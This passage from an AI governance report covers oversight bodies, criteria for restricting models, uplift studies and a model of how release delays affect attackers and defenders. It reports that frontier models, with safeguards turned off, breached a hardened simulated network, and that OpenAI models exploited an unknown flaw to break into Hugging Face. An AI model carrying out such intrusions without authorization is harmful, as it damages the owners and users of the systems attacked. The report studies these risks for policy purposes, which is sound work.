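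On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board review is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. The agreement sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

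The schedule is awkward for auditors, who may start a month before the companies have standards to audit against. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have 31 days before the board's target date, perhaps enough for limited assurance about one system. By the test in *Who Can Say No?*, the accord now has dates but lacks a named decision-maker, a number and a stop.

### Courts, legislatures, insiders, insurers and citizens

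Other institutions can check developers, and some can check governments and auditors too. Their powers differ a great deal.

| Check | What it can compel | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Damages, disclosure of documents, an end to unlawful conduct | Someone with a legal claim must sue |
| Legislatures | Testimony, new legal duties, conditions on public money | They act slowly and need a majority |
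| Whistleblower protection | An employer must not punish a protected report | An insider must know of the danger and come forward |
| Insurers | Nothing directly, but they can refuse cover or demand an audit first | The company must need the insurance |
| Citizens' assemblies | Nothing, unless a public body has agreed to follow them | Organizers choose the question and the evidence |

Courts have the strongest powers here, and they can use them against companies and also against governments, as the judges did in Bernstein's encryption case. But they mostly act after something has gone wrong. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, claiming that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. Goyal and colleagues count lawsuits over chatbots among the events behind recent calls for independent oversight. If a company refuses a researcher access, the researcher will usually have no legal claim.

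Legislatures can give other bodies powers that those bodies lack, as the bills before the US Congress would. They can also use the budget to control government users of AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that lawmakers attach the three questions to funding for military and intelligence systems, which are the least likely to have a public record. Officials could classify the contents of a decision record, but not its existence.

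Insiders may know things that auditors never think to ask about. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there and stayed, said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These were public warnings about the direction of the industry, but auditors would gain more from an employee who could tell them about a hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protected reporting channels and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards. SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks.

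An insurer has more reason to look closely than an auditor who just wants to keep a client, because the insurer's own money is at stake. But it cares only about losses it might have to pay, so a policy with a limit gives it little reason to worry about the largest disasters. Insurers have also asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require frontier developers to carry explicit cover when they sell to the state.

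In a citizens' assembly, ordinary residents, usually chosen by lot, hear expert evidence and have time to deliberate before making recommendations. The workshops behind the Montréal Declaration were an early attempt to involve the public in rules for AI, but the Declaration was not binding. An assembly would be too slow to rule on each new model. It might be better suited to deciding how many harmless models society should delay to catch a dangerous one, since experts have no special authority on that question.

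### Auditors who cannot stop anything

Under the accord, a company could release a model the day after receiving a damning audit. An auditor who cannot block a release can only advise, though publishing the advice may embarrass the company into following it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would write the power to order a stop into the contract that gives outsiders access. They cite a precedent from before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a bank, New York's clearing house, an association of banks, examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled members that failed the examination. Auditors could instead report to somebody who already has the power to order a stop, as assessors would under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Checking and stopping would then be done by different people, whereas the team that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would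 do both.

Regulators don't always use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest, when the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing supervisors' decisions not to act.

A contract also binds only those who sign it, and a company that would lose a lot of money by stopping could withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will need a law. They have no ready solution for open-weight models, because once a developer has published the weights, there is no company to place a supervisor in.

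### Too many vetoes

Dividing authority can also block useful technology. Suppose three bodies must all approve a model, and each independently misjudges 10% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. Together they would approve 0.1% of dangerous models (0.1³) but block 27% of safe ones (1 − 0.9³).

If refused models can appeal to a fourth body that has the same error rate and reviews every refusal afresh, the share of safe models that stay blocked falls to 2.7%, but the share of dangerous models that get out rises to about 10%. The appeal body becomes the single gatekeeper that the system was meant to avoid, because nearly all the dangerous models reach it and it wrongly releases one in ten.

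One way to keep the benefit of several checks is to limit appeals to whether there was enough evidence for the stop. Another is to keep each stop short. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a brief emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

Like developers, the bodies may also make the same mistakes as each other. If they all rely on the developer's own test results, three approvals will be worth little more than one. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for several audit teams that share no dependencies at the highest level of assurance.

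### Many hands

When several bodies approve a model that later does harm, each can blame the others. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose naming one owner for every important decision. Before anyone acts on it, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Staff would later add what happened to the record. The public would see the owner's name and whether someone had challenged the decision. Only the supervisor would know who had objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

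Audits involving several firms need a similar rule. Brundage and colleagues propose making one lead auditor responsible for the whole report, citing evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

Personal responsibility can make people too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge a decision's owner by how she handled the evidence and objections, not by how things turned out. If she ignored a warning without giving a written reason, a review could lead to a correction or a sanction. They admit that some failures will not be any one person's doing, however good the record is.

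## What should make an AI technology subject to restriction

Most models and research results are harmless, so whoever has the power to restrict AI technologies needs a criterion for picking out the rest. Ideally, the criterion would be measurable, developers could tell in advance whether a model would meet it, and it would seldom catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Every criterion proposed so far lacks at least one of these properties.

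### Severity and irreversibility

One criterion is how much damage the worst plausible misuse would do. Lawmakers usually count deaths and money, as the FRONTIER Act does.

It also matters whether anyone could undo the damage, as a bank can by refunding a stolen payment. Nobody can reverse a pandemic. The release itself is also irreversible if the developer publishes the model's weights.

A developer can usually tell in advance roughly how bad misuse could get. A model that designs viruses might start an epidemic, for example, but a voice-cloning program can't. The likelihood of the worst case is much harder to estimate. Almost any general-purpose model could contribute to some imaginable disaster, so a rule based on severity alone would restrict far too much.

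Such a rule can also miss harm that adds up over many small incidents. If criminals used cloned voices to take $500 from each of three million people, they would steal $1.5 billion, though no single theft would come near the FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 billion per incident. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a slower danger, in which a group uses fake media to win power and then uses that power to spread more fake media and block countermeasures. The rule could miss this too, because no single video would look catastrophic.

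### Marginal risk

Another criterion is marginal risk, which counts only what a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure for judging open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps. Here they are, applied to an open voice-cloning program:

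1. Specify the threat. A criminal phones a grandmother, imitates her grandson and asks for money.
2. Estimate the risk without the open model. Criminals already run this scam using their own voices.
3. Examine the existing defences. Some banks delay unusual transfers.
4. Present evidence of what the model adds. For example, researchers could compare how often people fall for a cloned voice and for an ordinary impostor.
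5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Families could agree on a password, but many wouldn't.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Nobody may know how many criminals would bother to learn the program.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not made clear how much risk open models added. Researchers had often disagreed because they were working on different steps of the risk analysis. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) calls one MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with a web search. Without that comparison, a model can look alarming even if it only repeats information available in a library.

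How much a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow either closed models or older technology for comparison. An open model as capable as the best hosted one may add a great deal to what a web search offers, but compared with the hosted model, it adds mainly what that model's safeguards would have stopped.

A developer can work through the first three steps before release, but the fourth usually requires an experiment. The answer to the fourth can change when a competitor releases something, and it can also become outdated. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. Two years later, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face.

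A baseline that moves with each release also lets small increases in risk compound. Suppose every new open model raises the number of successful attacks by 10% over the previous one, and reviewers consider 10% acceptable. After ten releases, all of which passed review, there are 2.6 times as many attacks (1.1¹⁰).

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would have researchers disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing anyway, and ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for a government or a professional body, which can set a rule for everyone. It is harder for a single company to follow, because its restraint may achieve little if its rivals publish.

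### Attackers and defenders

Publishing a dangerous result can also help people protect themselves against its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from each other, and whether they can understand and apply it. Publication therefore helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. This zone shifts with what researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps attackers who are already very capable, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

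Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it and it leads more people to work on a solution. But a good solution also has to exist and reach everyone who needs it. The table gives some of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples.

| What researchers publish | Is there a good fix? | How easily does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | Easily, through automatic updates |
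| A way to copy a building's master key | Only replacing the lock system | Slowly, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes not; HIV still has no vaccine | Where a vaccine exists, many people must take it |
| A method for cloning voices | Perhaps automatic detection | With difficulty, since it may mean monitoring phone calls |

Software researchers tend to favour disclosure because the flaws they find can usually be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying them, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so the other benefits of publication might still outweigh the loss.

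AI models that hack don't fit neatly into the table. They attack software, which defenders can patch, but they may find flaws faster than people can fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the latest British tests, a senior official at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't patch.

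No single number determines whether a method should be restricted. A developer knows its own method well but has to guess at attackers' skills and defenders' budgets. It withholds a useful warning from defenders if it underestimates them, and publishes an attack that nobody can stop if it overestimates them.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. US rules have mostly used 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model.

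Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. Training text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for most language models each token takes about six operations per parameter:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the EU threshold and well below the American one. No other criterion classifies a model as clearly so early as training compute does. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

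However, a count of operations is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less computation every year. If efficiency triples annually, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations could be matched with only 10²⁵ about two years later. A developer can also save computation by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

The count also leaves out computation after training. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview kept getting better at simulated attacks as testers let it process more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

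Small, specialized models can be dangerous too. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes language models, which could make existing biological knowledge accessible to more people, from biological design tools, which could let experts make something worse than anything in nature. Biden's order partly accounted for this by setting a threshold of only 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Conversely, a huge model may be harmless because it only forecasts the weather or because it performs poorly.

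Model size is still somewhat related to ability. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others, and argued that regulators should not treat them all alike. Compute thresholds work best for selecting models for closer examination, which is mostly how lawmakers use them. Under the EU Act, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must assess and reduce the model's risks, but can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also apply these requirements to models below the threshold.

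### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds, which the companies' safety frameworks use, are closer to what people worry about but harder to define and test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI classed a model's hacking ability as High if the model could "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. People could disagree about what counts as well defended or meaningful. The US government's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so outsiders can't debate its wording.

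Developers generally learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and their predictions can be badly wrong. ITPro reported that OpenAI's score on one hacking test rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with a model released a few months later. In December 2025 OpenAI therefore began planning for each new model as if it would reach the High level. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, though it means preparing safeguards that some models won't need.

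Two companies can also treat similar models differently. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. General tests don't measure help with weapons, so DeepSeek's model may have been less dangerous, but outsiders had no common test to determine whether it was.

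### What studies of novices have found in biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with similar people who don't. Two such studies from February 2026 had very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without biology expertise worked through eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and did the longer programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

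The other study took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

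Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks, including one where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their chance of success.

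People disagreed about why AI had not helped more. The reason may be that laboratory work needs hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach, or that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one task, participants had to choose materials at a computer before doing the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had tried a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56).

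This suggests that bad advice explains part of the result, though some people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, so a new trial with these models might find more uplift.

A regulator who relied only on the computer tasks would probably have restricted the models of 2025 too tightly. Better models were already available when Hong and colleagues published their laboratory result, about six months after the experiment ended, so a regulator who relied on it today might restrict newer models too little. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that rigorous long-term trials don't fit companies' release schedules, and recommends running one every six months to check whether quicker tests are reliable. It also recommends trials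 with experts, whom AI might help in different ways.

### Hacking with and without human help

AISI commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers carry out cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, so a model without safeguards might have helped more.

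In December 2026 AISI reported on models that worked without human help in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months preparing the test. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

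The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. AISI had also disabled one of the network's protections for technical reasons. But the test may also have understated what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the results.

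The result shows that these models can break into a well-secured network when nobody is actively defending it, but not how they would fare against an alert security team. If a model can carry out an attack without help, a test of how much it helps novices will understate the danger, because an attacker needs only money and access.

A model can cross the threshold on one test and not on another. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. A regulator that set its threshold at solving an Elite challenge would have cleared GPT-6 Astra, which later beat AISI's hardest network every time.

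Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI believed in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, and newer models have since exceeded that projection too.

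### Why any line is hard to draw

Better tests would not remove every difficulty. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe four problems that affect any attempt to limit access to research.

The *composition problem* is that two pieces of work that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Sandbrink's two kinds of biological AI are an example. A design tool may be usable only by experts, and a language model may provide only information that experts already have, but a language model that operates the design tool could put the tool's abilities within a novice's reach. Testing each model separately would miss this danger.

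The *slow drip problem* is that research advances in small steps, with no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. This is why each of the ten releases described earlier could pass review. Comparing every release with the state of the technology on the same fixed date would help, although somebody would have to choose the date.

The *conflation problem* is that what a field is trying to build may also be usable as a weapon. A program that finds software flaws, for example, can help people fix them or exploit them. A rule against dangerous subjects can't separate these uses, so regulators have to consider who gets the program and on what terms.

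Finally, the *defector problem* is that some researchers may gain an advantage by ignoring a restriction that everyone else follows. A restriction achieves less when there are more of these defectors and when they produce substitutes faster.

Ovadya and Whittlestone think restriction can still be useful despite these problems, since even a delay may help. But the problems suggest that no list of forbidden technologies will stay accurate for long.

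### One model, released two ways

Consider a model with the hacking ability that AISI found in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer could offer the model as a hosted service with safeguards, or publish the weights.

| Criterion | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | Serious, but the developer can withdraw the model | Equally serious, and permanent |
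| Marginal risk | Small if the safeguards work | Large, unless a similar open model already exists |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders can have it first | Both sides get it at once |
| Compute threshold | Above both the EU and US thresholds | The same |
| Capability threshold | Crossed, so release depends on the safeguards | Crossed, and most safeguards won't survive release |

The compute threshold treats the hosted and open releases alike, because training is over before the developer chooses between them. The capability test also gives them the same score if testers switch the safeguards off. The releases differ because the developer keeps control over a hosted model. Under a framework like OpenAI's, which requires safeguards for the most capable models, the hosted version might be acceptable, but the open one almost certainly would not be.

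A model's marginal risk can differ greatly depending on whether it is released as a hosted service or as open weights. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt one break-in, and 10% succeed with existing tools, making 100 break-ins. With open weights, all of them can use the new model and 30% succeed, which adds 200 break-ins. If a hosted service's safeguards stop 95% of the criminals from using the model, 50 get its help and 950 don't, so there are about 110 break-ins (15 + 95), an increase of 10.

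Suppose that another company has already published an equally capable model. There will be 300 break-ins whatever the developer does, so restricting its model hurts only legitimate users. Such a model may be published fairly soon. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects that during 2027 open models will reach the ability shown in the December test.

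The comparison of attackers and defenders is the least clear-cut. A developer that hosts its model can give security teams a head start, but only the teams it chooses, while open weights also reach the small hospitals and foreign governments it would leave out. Whether this wider access is worth the risk depends mostly on how quickly those organizations could fix the vulnerabilities they found.

### What a usable rule needs

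No criterion is good enough alone, but they can be applied in sequence. A compute threshold is an easy way to identify general-purpose models that need testing, with a separate route for small specialized tools such as those used in biology. Capability tests can then establish what a model does with its safeguards off and ample computing power. If the model crosses the capability threshold, an analysis of marginal risk can consider each kind of release separately, using a baseline that doesn't rise over time. If a trial would take longer than the release schedule allows, the rule must also specify who bears the risk of a wrong guess in the meantime.

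Restrictions should come in degrees. Özcan and colleagues propose making access more open as developers demonstrate that it is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crossed the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, as they do for sensitive medical databases. Others could work in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they use the model without handling its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to AI safety institutes and specialists in each danger, so their proposal gives more detail on what happens on either side of a threshold than on where to set it.

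A restriction also needs a way to end. Özcan and colleagues expect their tiers to change as safeguards improve, for example if people find reliable ways to trace the use of a published model. Ovadya and Whittlestone point to human-subjects review boards, which can suspend studies they have already approved. Similarly, a board for AI could reopen a refusal when the facts change.

The simplest arrangement would be to give each restriction a renewable expiry date, like the one on final orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Good grounds for lifting a restriction early would include a comparable open model, a defence now in wide use, or new evidence that the original test overestimated the danger. Restrictions should still be lifted in stages, with wider hosted access before any release of weights, because only the release is irreversible.

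The rule should also name in advance the test that will decide whether a model is restricted, because different tests can lead to different decisions. Suppose a regulator had restricted models as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model that appeared in June, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks but got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5 on a longer simulated attack. Judging by the short tasks, the restriction would seem to have lost its purpose, but a regulator worried about complete attacks could have kept it in place because of the longer test.

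## Whether restriction delays the people it is aimed at

A ban on publishing models as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 would have had about four months to work before GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched it on short tasks. That delay would have helped if criminals had to wait while hospitals secured their networks, but it would have done harm if a foreign intelligence service already had a similar model and only the hospitals had to wait. Disputes about restriction are often about who has to wait and for how long, because both sides usually expect the capability to spread eventually.

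### The access ratchet

Ovadya and Whittlestone compare the spread of a misusable technology to a ratchet. People with bad intentions learn that the technology exists and might help them. Then somebody makes it easy enough for them to use. If it benefits them, they keep using it. Each step widens access and is rarely undone.

For more than a year, people needed some technical skill to generate convincing photographs of people who don't exist. Then websites appeared that let anyone do it instantly. People who set up fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose, but now they could use generated faces instead.

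If restriction can seldom reverse the spread of a technology, it mostly delays it. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that society could use the time to strengthen its defences. The delay is much less useful if no defence is being developed, or if the restriction delays defenders longer than attackers.

### A model of who waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when a restriction delays the wrong people. It considers three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, put effort into finding a substitute, which could be a rival AI model, a stolen copy or one they build themselves. Ordinary defenders, such as software maintainers and small organizations, also look for substitutes but often have fewer ways to get them. Casual misusers would do harm with an easily available model but won't put much effort into getting one.

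In Commey's model, skilled adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries (λS) and 0.70 for defenders (λD), so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average (1 ÷ 0.95) and defenders wait 1.43. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.

With a constant rate λ, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model makes a difference to a group only if it would otherwise still be waiting. So if having the model is worth q to a group, publication adds on average:

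added capability after t years = q × e^(−λt)

| Time since the decision | Skilled adversaries | Ordinary defenders | Casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.79q | 0.84q | nearly q |
| One year | 0.39q | 0.50q | nearly q |
| Two years | 0.15q | 0.25q | nearly q |

Most skilled adversaries would have found a substitute within a year anyway, so publication helps them less than it helps defenders. Casual misusers gain close to the full q because they almost never find substitutes.

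Publication helps adversaries more than defenders if defenders are the faster group. With λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, it adds 0.82q to adversaries after one year and only 0.22q to defenders. Adversaries can also gain more if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. At the baseline rates, the two groups gain equally after one year if the model is about 28% more useful to adversaries (e^0.25 ≈ 1.28). Commey's baseline assumes it is 16% more useful to them, so defenders still gain slightly more, 0.47 to 0.43.

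### Why a bigger gain for defenders is not enough

The formula measures who gains capability, not how much good or harm they do with it. Suppose, for example, that a model worth q lets defenders prevent $100 million of damage a year and lets skilled adversaries cause an extra $100 million. One year after publication, defenders are preventing about $50 million more a year than they would have under restriction, and adversaries are causing about $39 million more. Casual misusers have gained the whole q, so if they use it to do more than about $11 million of damage a year, which is the difference between those two figures, publication has made things worse.

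An open release is permanent and gives users independence, which could tip the balance either way. Even removable safeguards matter, because a casual misuser may not bother to remove them, although a skilled adversary will. In Commey's baseline, safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%.

The case for restriction is weakest against a hostile state that already has an equally capable model. Restriction then has to be justified by the casual misuse and irreversible losses it prevents. A government that cites a rival power to defend a restriction therefore needs to show that the rival doesn't already have the capability.

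### The defender-first window

A compromise is to give selected defenders the AI model early and publish it later. Early access helps only if the defenders find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. In Commey's model, it succeeds only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

Suppose that defenders finish at a constant rate μ, and that the window lasts τ years. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λSt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

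∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λSt) dt = μ/(μ+λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λS) is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no deadline. The bracketed term is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline.

Commey gives a case to check this against, with slow defenders (μ = 0.5), fast adversaries (λS = 4) and a one-year window. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the bracket is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. Their product is 0.110, which matches the paper. In this case, a one-year head start fails 89% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine.

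Commey's baseline is more favorable to defenders. It sets μ at 2.5, so they need 4.8 months on average. With λS at 0.95 and a three-month window, the chance of success is 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.25)), or about 42%. The table applies the formula to other windows and to faster and slower defenders, keeping λS at 0.95.

| Average time defenders need | Two-week window | Three months | One year | No deadline |
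|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 36% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| 4.8 months | 9% | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| Two years | 2% | 10% | 26% | 34% |

Making defenders faster often helps more than lengthening the window. Defenders who need a month and have three are better off than defenders who need two years and have unlimited time. So a developer could fund patching and support small organizations as well as delay the release. Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date.

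In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, and wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. The delay may have been useful for that, but at the baseline rates two weeks would rarely be long enough for defenders to protect themselves. The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

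### What the model assumes

Commey makes four main assumptions:

1. The developer keeps to the release plan it announces.
2. Each group finds substitutes at a steady rate, independently of the other.
3. A substitute is either good enough or useless, with nothing in between.
4. One can add up all the benefits and harms, discount later ones, and subtract a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse.

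The constant rates probably overstate defenders' chances in short windows. They imply that defenders are as likely to finish in the first week as in any later week they reach, whereas real defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and test it before anyone can install it. The formula also describes a single representative deployment, so a 42% chance of success doesn't mean that 42% of hospitals are safe.

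Commey ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs to find out which policy does best overall. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower, but in 32.3% when they were wider, nearly as often as safeguarded open release (33.4%).

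In the scans, whether controlled access was worthwhile depended more on the amount of casual misuse than on the speed of skilled adversaries, even though the model was built to study delay. The share of cases won by controlled access rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It fell from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversaries' speed.

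### How far open models trail closed ones

The most direct evidence on substitutes is how long open models take to match closed ones. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the hacking ability of the open model GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

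These figures don't show that the lag in hacking ability shrank and then grew again, because the tests and methods differ. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Lee and Barry's estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag is six to seven months counting back from October, but about five counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in mid-August. The choice of test matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare for a test they have seen.

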